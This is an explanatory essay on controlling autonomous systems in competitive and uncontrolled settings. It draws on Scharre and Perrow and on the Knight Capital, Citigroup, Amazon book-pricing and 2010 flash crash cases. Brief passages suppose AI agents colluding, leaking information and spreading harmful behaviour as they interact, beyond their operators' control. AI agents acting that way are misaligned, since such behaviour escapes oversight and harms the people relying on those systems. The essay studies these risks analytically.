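# Autonomous systems in competitive and uncontrolled environments: lessons from non-military cases

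## What autonomous systems face in competitive and uncontrolled environments

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, though a person may be watching and may be able to stop it. A household thermostat is a very simple example. Others include programs that trade shares, programs that set prices in online shops, self-driving cars and language-model agents. In a language-model agent, a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe such an agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Self-driving cars, chess engines and older rule-based automation run the same kind of loop.

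The designer of a driverless car cannot know in advance exactly when the car must stop or turn left on a crowded street, so the car has to determine this from its sensor data. Operators accept this autonomy because approving each turn would defeat the purpose of automation, but it means they have to trust behaviour that nobody specified step by step.

### Control, and the time it takes

Control over an autonomous system is the operator's ability to predict what it will do, limit it, and stop it in time to prevent serious harm. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre (2016) treats prediction as a way to limit a system, because an operator who knows the conditions under which it fails can keep it out of them. The operator also needs to be able to stop the system in case the prediction is wrong.

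The harm a wrong prediction does depends heavily on how long it goes uncorrected. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a failing system could do before its operator can correct it. Damage potential grows with the hazard of the task and the setting (the same car is far more dangerous among pedestrians than on a closed track) and with the delay between the failure and the correction. If the harm accrues at a steady rate, the total is that rate multiplied by the delay. Suppose a trading program loses ten dollars on every order and sends a thousand orders a second. If its operator needs one minute to work out what is wrong and switch it off, the program loses 600,000 dollars in that time.

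Scharre describes three arrangements for human oversight. A machine may halt after each task until a person approves the next, in which case it is not autonomous under the definition above. It may keep running while a person watches and can interrupt it. Or it may run with nobody able to step in soon enough, like the thermostat in an empty house. The second arrangement can turn into the third without anyone deciding to change it. For example, Scharre describes handing an inattentive passenger a steering wheel at highway speed in dense traffic as "merely the illusion of control".

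Complex autonomous systems mostly behave sensibly and predictably under ordinary conditions, but their operators usually do not know the conditions under which that behaviour will fail. This is partly because the programs are so large. Scharre cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing, so a well-tested program of a million lines would still contain between 100 and 500 errors. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, can also make mistakes that a person would not make and would have trouble anticipating. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, image classifiers that generally matched people at recognising objects also identified patterns resembling television static as animals, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

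### Rivals and surprises

An operator can fail to foresee an event because someone worked to cause it, or because the range of possible events is too large. In a competitive environment, other parties gain when the system does badly. In an uncontrolled environment, the operator can neither fix events in advance nor list them all. *Multiagent Framework*, a chapter of a textbook on artificial intelligence, similarly distinguishes strategic agents, which act on their own goals, from "nature", which has no preferences and may act at random. Few settings are purely competitive; in the textbook's example, two neighbouring shops compete for customers but both want a clean street.

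A stock market is mainly competitive. The exchange fixes the trading hours, the permitted kinds of order and the format of each message, so designers can list most of the kinds of event that a trading program will meet, but not what rivals will do with them. A city street is mainly uncontrolled. The other drivers want roughly what the car's operator wants, which is to arrive without a collision, but no engineer can list everything that may turn up on a road. An open computer network is both competitive and uncontrolled, because anyone may put anything on it and some of those people are thieves. Reid and colleagues write that agents on the open internet work through public infrastructure that no central authority governs, among counterparties their operators may not know. They find that the means of control move out of the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent.

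The distinction matters in practice because the usual ways of making software reliable guard against chance faults, not against an adversary looking for weak points. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* illustrates this with cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers prove their identity to each other. A protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet one published protocol carried a serious flaw for twelve years before anyone noticed, and another, which Needham had helped design, for seventeen. The paper compares designing these protocols to programming a computer under the devil's control, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst moments, rather than one that merely breaks down. Schneier's foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* notes that many critical programs withstand chance failures, but that withstanding an intelligent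 adversary is an entirely different problem.

Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. That rate may be acceptable on a street, where inputs arrive more or less by chance. But it offers little protection against a rival who profits from the failure, because the rival will look for that input and, once they find it, send it every time.

### Normal accidents

Some accidents can happen without a rival or a freak event. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2012) recalls that he began thinking about how organisations fail when he was asked in 1979 for a paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He published his book *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected and set off a cascade.

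Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), who think Perrow is too pessimistic about prevention, define both in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, which produce sequences of events that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling is a link between parts so direct that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A complex but loosely coupled system will still surprise its operators, but they have time to stop, think and try something else.

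Three Mile Island shows the two at work together. *Book Review*, a commentary on Perrow's book for a university course, describes the sequence. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from some seals and stopped two cooling pumps, probably by causing a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but their valves had been closed since maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid an indicator light that might have revealed this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. All this happened in thirteen seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves, and the relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes. Each fault was ordinary and had a remedy, but the accident came from their combination.

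"Normal" therefore means built into the system, not frequent. Such an accident may be very unlikely on any given day and still be almost certain in the long run. If each run carries an independent chance p of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent over a million runs and more than 99.99 per cent over ten million, which an autonomous program may complete in an afternoon.

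The formula assumes that the operator knows p, which is seldom true. *Normal* accidents come from combinations that nobody thought of. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this tradition to present-day AI, explains that designers would probably have removed the behaviour if they had foreseen it. Adding safety devices may not help, because each new device can interact with the other parts. Dulac and colleagues describe how, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. Perrow favoured modular designs, which loosen the coupling so that a failure stays in the module where it began.

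Perrow did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because the people in charge had not played safe. Fukushima's operator admitted in 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Scharre does include Fukushima among his examples of normal accidents. Perrow's stricter usage seems better, because when an operator skips a precaution it knew about, the accident that follows is weak evidence that complexity made accidents unavoidable. The first question to ask about any failure is therefore whether someone had been warned about the risk.

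### A thousand copies of one mistake

Fukushima illustrates common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many supposedly separate units fail at once. The plant's thirteen backup generators were meant to cover for one another, but most of them stood on low ground behind the same 30-foot wall. A wave more than 40 feet high came over the wall and disabled twelve of the generators.

Failures that depend on one another are common in software, because every copy of a program contains the same errors. If a thousand human drivers meet the same odd situation one morning, and each independently has a one per cent chance of misjudging it, about ten will get it wrong, and hardly ever more than twenty or so. If the drivers are replaced by a thousand identical driverless cars, whose shared program has a one per cent chance of mishandling the situation, the average is still ten errors, but there is a 99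 per cent chance that no car fails and a one per cent chance that all thousand fail together. A city's police and tow trucks can cope with ten stranded or crashed cars, but a thousand within a few minutes would be much harder to handle, and a long record of mornings without failures gives little warning that this could happen.

Scharre attributes the human advantage to idiosyncrasy: different people in the same situation come to different conclusions, which protects a large group against mass failure. He concludes that an operator has to judge risk by the combined damage potential of every unit of a type in service, not by that of one unit. The comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because people share training and rumours and can panic together. Identical machines also have an advantage once someone has found the fault, because one correction repairs the whole fleet. However,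 this helps only after the first failure, which may involve every machine.

Common-mode failure and tight coupling often occur together, but they are separate mechanisms. Unconnected cars can fail at the same moment because they run the same program. In a tightly coupled plant, a failure can spread quickly even if the parts are all different. Systems with both properties are more vulnerable. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that harmful patterns of behaviour spread faster among AI agents that are too close and too similar.

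### What competition adds

Scharre notes that everyone involved with a spacecraft or a nuclear power plant is trying to make it work safely, and he asks how competition changes the theory of normal accidents. He lists six further ways failures can arise: incomplete information, a faster pace, unanticipated interactions between rival systems, hacking, false data, and the exploitation of predictable behaviour.

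Incomplete information is the mildest of these and contributes to several of the others. Competitors do not show each other their programs, so an operator can test a system against past data or simulated rivals, but not against the programs it will meet. Pace matters because in many contests the gain goes to whoever acts first. Each operator then has a reason to remove the pause in which a person might have checked something, since a firm that keeps it may lose business to one that doesn't. Removing the pause also removes the slack that kept the coupling loose.

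When two fast programs interact without information about each other's design, each may work as its designers intended while together they do something neither firm wanted. The cause is often a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its later input, directly or through other systems. Testing each program alone will not reveal this loop. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that safety evaluations of single AI agents today cannot predict the collusion, cascading failures and information leaks that emerge when several interact.

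Hacking, false data and exploitation of predictable behaviour all require someone who intends harm or profit, but they differ in what the attacker manipulates. A hacker gets into the system itself. Scharre mentions two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. False data leaves the program intact but misleads it about the world through signals or messages made for that purpose. An attacker who exploits predictable behaviour can do so without breaking in or supplying false data, by learning what the system always does in a certain situation and then creating that situation. If a driverless car always stops for pedestrians, for example, anyone can hold it up by standing in the road. Ordinary engineering improvements do not help much here because the car is already working as intended.

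Guarding against this last danger conflicts with keeping control of the system. An operator must be able to predict a system to control it, but Scharre observes that a system others can predict is open to this kind of manipulation. Secrecy helps up to a point by keeping outsiders from predicting the system while its operator still can. But it also prevents rival firms from foreseeing how their programs will interact, so an operator in a competitive environment gives up some safety whether or not it keeps its system secret.

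### Why the evidence comes from civilian life

Writing about autonomous weapons in 2016, Scharre noted that they "generally do not exist". For evidence of how autonomous systems behave among rivals, he turned to stock trading, and above all to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a leading index of American shares lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. Two years later, in a talk recorded in Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, he used the example again and described share trading as a field where an arms race in speed and automation had already happened, with programs interacting in unexpected ways and people exploiting the ones they could predict. He added that a market has a regulator who can halt trading and a war has none, which limits the comparison.

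Civilian cases are worth studying even if the comparison with war is imperfect. There are many of them, because firms run these systems every working day, and they happen on exchanges and streets, where outsiders notice when something goes wrong. Officials investigate the serious ones and have access to records that a company would not volunteer. After the flash crash, the two American agencies that oversee share and futures trading published their joint findings in under five months. Because the findings were public, other researchers have been able to dispute them. However, inquiries follow failures much more often than successes, so the public record underrepresents cases in which a limit or an alert supervisor stopped the trouble early.

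## Errors that outrun the operator: Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, because one of its programs kept sending orders to the stock market long after it had finished the job. No rival had deceived the program, nor had anyone hacked it. Competition mattered mainly because other traders had no reason to refuse trades that Knight had not meant to make.

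The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, set out the causes in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight Capital agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. In its own results for the third quarter of 2012, the firm reported $457.6 million in trading losses from that day, or $461.1 million with related costs.

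### Old code on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. It sent some of its orders to the exchanges through a router, a program that decides how to split an order and where to send each piece. If a customer's order, called the parent order, is for 5,000 shares and no single exchange has that many on offer, the router sends smaller child orders to several places until the purchases add up to 5,000. The router has to count the shares already bought, because otherwise it will keep buying after the parent order is filled.

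An old function of the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps because another application needed it. Power Peg could then no longer detect when a parent order was complete. Knight did not retest it, presumably because nobody expected to use it again.

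Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange prepared a new programme for small investors' orders, which the SEC approved only four weeks before its planned start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code to let its customers take part and to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. "Yes" now meant the exchange's new programme on a server with the new code, but still meant Power Peg on a server with the old code.

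Knight began installing the new code on eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one of them. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

None of these steps did harm when Knight took it. The 2005 change broke a function Knight no longer used, and the reused flag was safe as long as all eight servers ran the same code. *Everything but the Software* (2026) cites the case as evidence that inherited code caused trouble long before AI coding agents, since nobody could understand the failure from the new program alone.

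### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders in rapid succession after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades per order, and nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not have and would need to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

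Outsiders saw the problem almost at once. When the market opened, alarms went off at the market-data firm quoted in *Nanex* (2012) for hundreds of stocks, some trading more than 100 times a second. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), exchange officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35, but its traders and supervisors struggled to work out which of their systems was at fault.

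Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market, and one of their attempted repairs spread it from one server to all eight. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which was a natural thing to try because the trouble had started the same morning the firm introduced the new software. But those servers still contained the old Power Peg code, and flagged orders arriving there now activated it too.

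The router ran for about 45 minutes, but accounts differ on who stopped it. According to the report on Slashdot, the exchange called several times before it decided to shut Knight off. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second-hand account based partly on insiders, someone flipped the firm's kill switch (a control that stops all its systems at once) at 10:15.

Knight then had to sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*, so most of the trades stood. Knight ultimately lost about seven cents for every dollar of unwanted positions. It survived the week by raising $400 million from investors, who could convert their holdings into shares at $1.50 each. The following July, it merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

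### The controls Knight had

Knight had quite a few controls, but they sat either before the router or after the trade, and the fault was in between.

The earliest warning came at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. The faulty installation had also affected orders that some customers sent for the early-morning session, and an internal system began e-mailing a group of employees about it. It sent 97 messages, which named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. An employee who read them would have had time to find the missed server, but only if they recognised the name of a function that the firm had dropped nine years earlier.

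Knight also checked incoming orders for mistakes at three points before the router, but the 212 customer orders contained none. Another control required an order's price to be within 9.5 per cent of the best market price. It did not apply to orders that customers had submitted for the opening auction before the market opened, including all 212. Even where it did apply, it would not have limited the number of orders at ordinary prices.

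The router had no check that compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. This seems the most valuable of the missing controls that the SEC lists, because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the fault. An engineer could have written it without knowing about Power Peg, the flag or the eighth server, since it would only have to detect that the router had bought more than the customer asked for.

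After the trades, the surplus shares went into an internal account with a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached more than 3,000 times that amount. If they grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Exceeding the limit did not stop the trading because Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

Senior staff saw positions building up in the account at the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't show the position limits, so they had to know each one by heart. The screen raised no alarms, and under heavy trading it lagged and showed inaccurate figures. The account also collected leftover positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. According to a footnote in the SEC order, Knight had an automatic shutdown triggered by losses for certain strategies of one trading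 group, but it had nothing similar for the router.

Knight had had a warning, so the combination of a dead function, a moved counter and a reused flag does not quite fit Perrow's idea of a normal accident. In October 2011 one of its desks mistakenly used test data from a weekend drill to quote prices on the Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders, or what would stop them if they did. In its formal review of its controls, Knight had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended.

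The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight for violations that included breaching its market access rule, which requires brokers to keep automatic limits on what they send to exchanges. One of the SEC's enforcement chiefs said at the time that firms must ask of each component "what safety nets are in place" if it malfunctions. A second check of the eight servers would probably have prevented the loss.

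### The cost of each minute

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, it took about 28 minutes to lose as much as its entire revenue for the previous quarter, which was $289 million according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012).

The table shows how much an earlier halt might have saved. The middle columns assume the loss grew at a constant rate. The last column assumes the rate rose steadily from zero, so the loss after t minutes was 460 × (t/45)² million dollars.

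| Halt after | Loss at an even rate | Saving at an even rate | Loss at a climbing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million | $51 million |

The true path was probably somewhere between the two. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared that morning's volume on the New York Stock Exchange with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 per cent above average in the first minute and 116 per cent above by the third, and peaked at about six times the average at 9:58. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the climb, because normal volume is heaviest just after the opening. But small positions are cheaper to unwind than large ones, because selling a large holding pushes the price down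 further, so the even-rate figures probably understate how much an early halt would have saved.

On either assumption, disconnecting the router when the exchange telephoned at about 9:35 would have avoided nearly nine-tenths of the loss, if not more. Knight's staff could have done this without understanding the fault. However, cutting off a firm that handles a tenth of the country's share trading is expensive if the alarm turns out to be false, and a technician who has not yet found the problem will want a few more minutes. It therefore matters to decide beforehand who may disconnect a system and on what evidence. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no such guidance.

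### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Ten years later Citigroup's London trading arm made a far bigger mistake but lost about a tenth as much as Knight had. Two British regulators investigated and fined the firm a total of £61.6 million: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices behaviour in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million on the morning of 2 May 2022. The order form had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the form produced an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have been the number of units times the price.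 But the price feed was down and the program had substituted a price of minus one, so the screen showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

Citigroup's order system had soft blocks, which were warnings the trader could override, and hard blocks, which stopped an order regardless. This basket set off 711 warnings, 65 of which the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts as hard blocks. They appeared in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override all the soft warnings with one button without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list and gave no total because market data was missing. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion after the hard blocks, and the trader clicked "OK".

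| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still live when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Only 0.3 per cent of the basket was sold, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A leading index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

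The automatic limits prevented much of the damage and could easily have prevented all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had no such block until eleven days after the accident. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far. Staff had widened the threshold for this control from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

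The selling program's slow pace also limited the loss. The program was designed to spread a sale over the whole day in small pieces, so in almost fourteen minutes it sold less than a hundredth of the $189 billion it had received. The same delay would have cost far more if the program had sold as fast as it could.

### Watching and stopping

The staff monitoring Citigroup's trading did not stop any of it. The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking a junior colleague's booking, and needed several attempts to cancel the sale. The team responsible for monitoring was on leave, and the desk covering for it passed on none of the 284 alerts it received about oversized orders while it was busy with clients asking why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk twenty minutes after the trader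 had cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

More staff and better screens would have helped both firms, but a person watching still has to notice the problem, believe it, work out what to switch off and manage to do so, all while the program keeps trading. A hard block acts before the order leaves, so there is almost no delay in which losses can grow. However, a limit low enough to catch every error will sometimes stop a legitimate trade.

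Automatic checks can also fail silently. The PRA describes an earlier Citigroup incident, from May 2021, that closely resembles Knight's. Four months before it, staff had asked for the removal of some checks in the firm's order router that duplicated checks made elsewhere. Because of a software bug, removing them also switched off the control against duplicate orders. When a client's order then went wrong, the router generated 1,066,493 child orders in one stock, at about 600 a second. The firm's monitoring missed the problem because its alerts came from the control that was off. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped it by 14:45. A million orders take about half an hour at that rate, so the router had probably been generating orders for some twelve minutes before anyone noticed.

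*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes a more careful firm, Tyler Capital in London. Its trading programs ran on a computer beside an exchange near Chicago, and it monitored them through two transatlantic cables that the network provider had deliberately laid far apart. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both cables. The programs kept trading normally, and the firm still had a slower way to monitor them, but the head of trading decided this was not good enough and used the kill switch. This rule was much stricter than Knight's because it treated the loss of good monitoring as sufficient reason to stop.

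Even so, the firm took almost 30 minutes after the first alert to use the kill switch. At Knight's average rate of loss, a delay that long would have cost about $300 million. Min and Borch think the firm would have acted faster if the trading itself had been failing, but they conclude that even a very well-run organisation may need automatic controls to back up its staff.

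## Feedback loops between competing algorithms

Knight's router sent bad orders because of a fault in its own code. A feedback loop between rival programs needs no such fault.

### Two booksellers

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, from Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept checking the page until he had worked out both sellers' pricing rules, as he recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

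Both rules make sense on their own. Profnath evidently wanted its price to be slightly below every other seller's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy to resell it, so it needed a higher price. Either program would have changed its price once and stopped if its rival's price had been fixed, but because each reacted to the other, every change led to another.

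Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A price of $100 therefore passes $1 million after 39 rounds and $23 million after 52. If the price began near $100 and went through one round a day, the spiral had been running for about six weeks when Eisen's laboratory came across it.

More generally, suppose one seller charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first seller's. Each round multiplies both prices by *ab*, so prices rise without limit if *ab* is greater than one and fall towards zero if it is less than one. Two sellers who each undercut the other by one per cent will halve their prices in about 35 rounds. Neither seller can tell from its own multiplier whether prices will spiral upwards, because bordeebook's 1.27 would not have caused this against a rival who charged three-quarters of its price.

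Bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's price. Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A ceiling of $1,000 in either would have ended the spiral.

The mistake cost the sellers little because nobody was likely to buy a book at that price, and because they had weeks to notice it. If the two sellers' algorithms had each repriced once a second, the same rules would have pushed the price to $23 million in less than a minute.

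### Nine per cent of the last minute

Programs that trade shares and futures react to each other many times a second, as they did in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which was over within about half an hour. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the SEC, testified that the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down 3.9 per cent at 2:42 p.m., on a day of bad news about European government debt. It then lost another 573 points in five minutes. According to CNNMoney, the plunge briefly erased $1 trillion of market value.

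The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, published their staff's final findings that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the central passages. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company owned many shares, and selling the futures would protect it if share prices fell. The staff did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed.

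Selling 75,000 contracts at once would have driven the price down, so the company used a program to spread out the sale. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A volume rule is usually sensible, since heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. But as the investment magazine aiCIO pointed out, the rule treated volume from people trying to sell the same as volume from people who wanted to buy.

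Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and hold most positions only briefly. These firms soon wanted to sell the contracts, and much of the trading consisted of them and other short-term traders passing the same positions back and forth. The CFTC's chairman, quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, called this "hot potato volume". Each pass counted as volume, so the selling program sold faster even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. A blog post, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), identifies this loop as the core of the official account.

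A rough model shows how strong the loop could become. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *k* trades in all, counting the sale itself and every resale, and all other trading comes to *U* contracts a minute. If the program's sales settle at a steady rate of *s* contracts a minute, then *s* = 0.09 × (*U* + *ks*), which gives *s* = 0.09*U* / (1 − 0.09*k*). Without any reselling, *k* is 1 and the program sells about 0.1*U* a minute. With *k* at 5 it sells 0.16*U*, and with *k* at 10 it sells 0.9*U*. Once *k* exceeds about 11, there is no steady rate, and sales grow every minute until the order is complete. This is the same condition as in the booksellers' case, with 0.09 × *k* in place of *ab*. The model leaves out prices and the chance that fast traders would have traded among themselves anyway, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not an estimate of its size on the day.

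By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The mutual fund company starts its selling program |
| 2:42 | The Dow stands 3.9 per cent below the previous day's close |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses E-mini trading |
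| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:47 | The Dow hits its low, 9.16 per cent down |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the plunge |

### A share for a penny

On 6 May, the fall spread from futures to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who buy something where it is cheap and sell the same thing where it costs more. They bought E-minis and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks it. The same kind of trading normally keeps prices in the two markets together.

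Shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, including some at one penny.

CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes how such prices could come about. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell a share at whatever price is available once its price falls to a certain level. A falling price triggers some of these orders, and if there are few buyers, the resulting sales push the price low enough to trigger more. Dealers with a duty to offer a price at all times could meet it with stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at a penny, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the other buyers had left, the penny was the best price available, and the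 exchange's computers matched it with the next order to sell.

About 86 per cent of shares and funds never fell as much as 10 per cent below their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from that price, but investors who had sold at 40 per cent below it bore the loss because their trades stood.

The five-second pause came from an automatic rule of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the rule takes effect when a chain of stop orders is about to move the price more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent. Traders can then place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carries out no trades until it reopens with an auction. CME Group, which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to place the orders that led to the rally (CME Group, 2010).

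The timing supports the company's claim that the pause helped, though it had an interest in saying so and buyers might have been about to return anyway. If the pause did help, it did so by bringing buyers back, because it hardly slowed the selling program. The program set its pace by the volume of the whole previous minute, which a five-second pause barely changed, and it still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

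### Disputes over the cause

Newspapers concluded from the official findings that one clumsy trade had crashed the market. The day after the findings were published, CME Group objected that the order made up only 1.3 per cent of E-mini volume on the day of the crash. It said the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

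The 1.3 per cent figure is weak evidence that the order was small, because most of the volume came from traders who would not keep what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides, so they could separate investors who were changing their holdings from traders who were passing contracts along. Between 2:32 and the pause, investors reducing their holdings sold 33,944 more contracts than the other investors bought. The program sold about 35,000 in that time, roughly the entire gap. Other investors might have behaved differently without it, but by this measure the order was very large.

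CME Group's point about the rally is much harder to answer. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes of the fall and 40,000 in the six minutes or so after it, so it was selling more than twice as fast while the price rose. Its sales alone cannot explain the direction of the price, and anyone who blames them for the fall also has to explain why buyers withdrew and then returned.

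Nanex, the market-data firm whose alarms went off during the Knight episode, obtained the seller's trading records. According to aiCIO, Nanex concluded that the seller's program had behaved well and had stopped altogether when the price dropped sharply. It blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and then sold them as fast as they could, 2,000 or more at a time. Nanex's chief executive told Euromoney that one trader had bought 3,000 contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds.

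The regulators' description of a program that ignored price is hard to reconcile with this, and CME Group's figure partly supports Nanex. If volume is rising, a program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume will account for less than 9 per cent of the current minute's. But for its share to fall to 5 per cent, volume would have to grow by 80 per cent every minute, or nearly eightfold over three and a half minutes. It seems more likely that the program, or someone supervising it, kept sales below the 9 per cent rate.

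Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, told aiCIO that the resales had played a role but that the mutual fund's order was "the domino that started the decline". In his own statement, *Crash Cart* (2010), he wrote that there was "no one culprit". He and Nanex were partly answering different questions, since Chilton was asking what set off the fall and Nanex was asking what made it so steep.

### What the fast traders did

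In a June 2010 survey, more than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers blamed the flash crash on too much reliance on computers and high-frequency trading, according to slides for an earlier version of *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko and colleagues. The slides also give the paper's opposite conclusion, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

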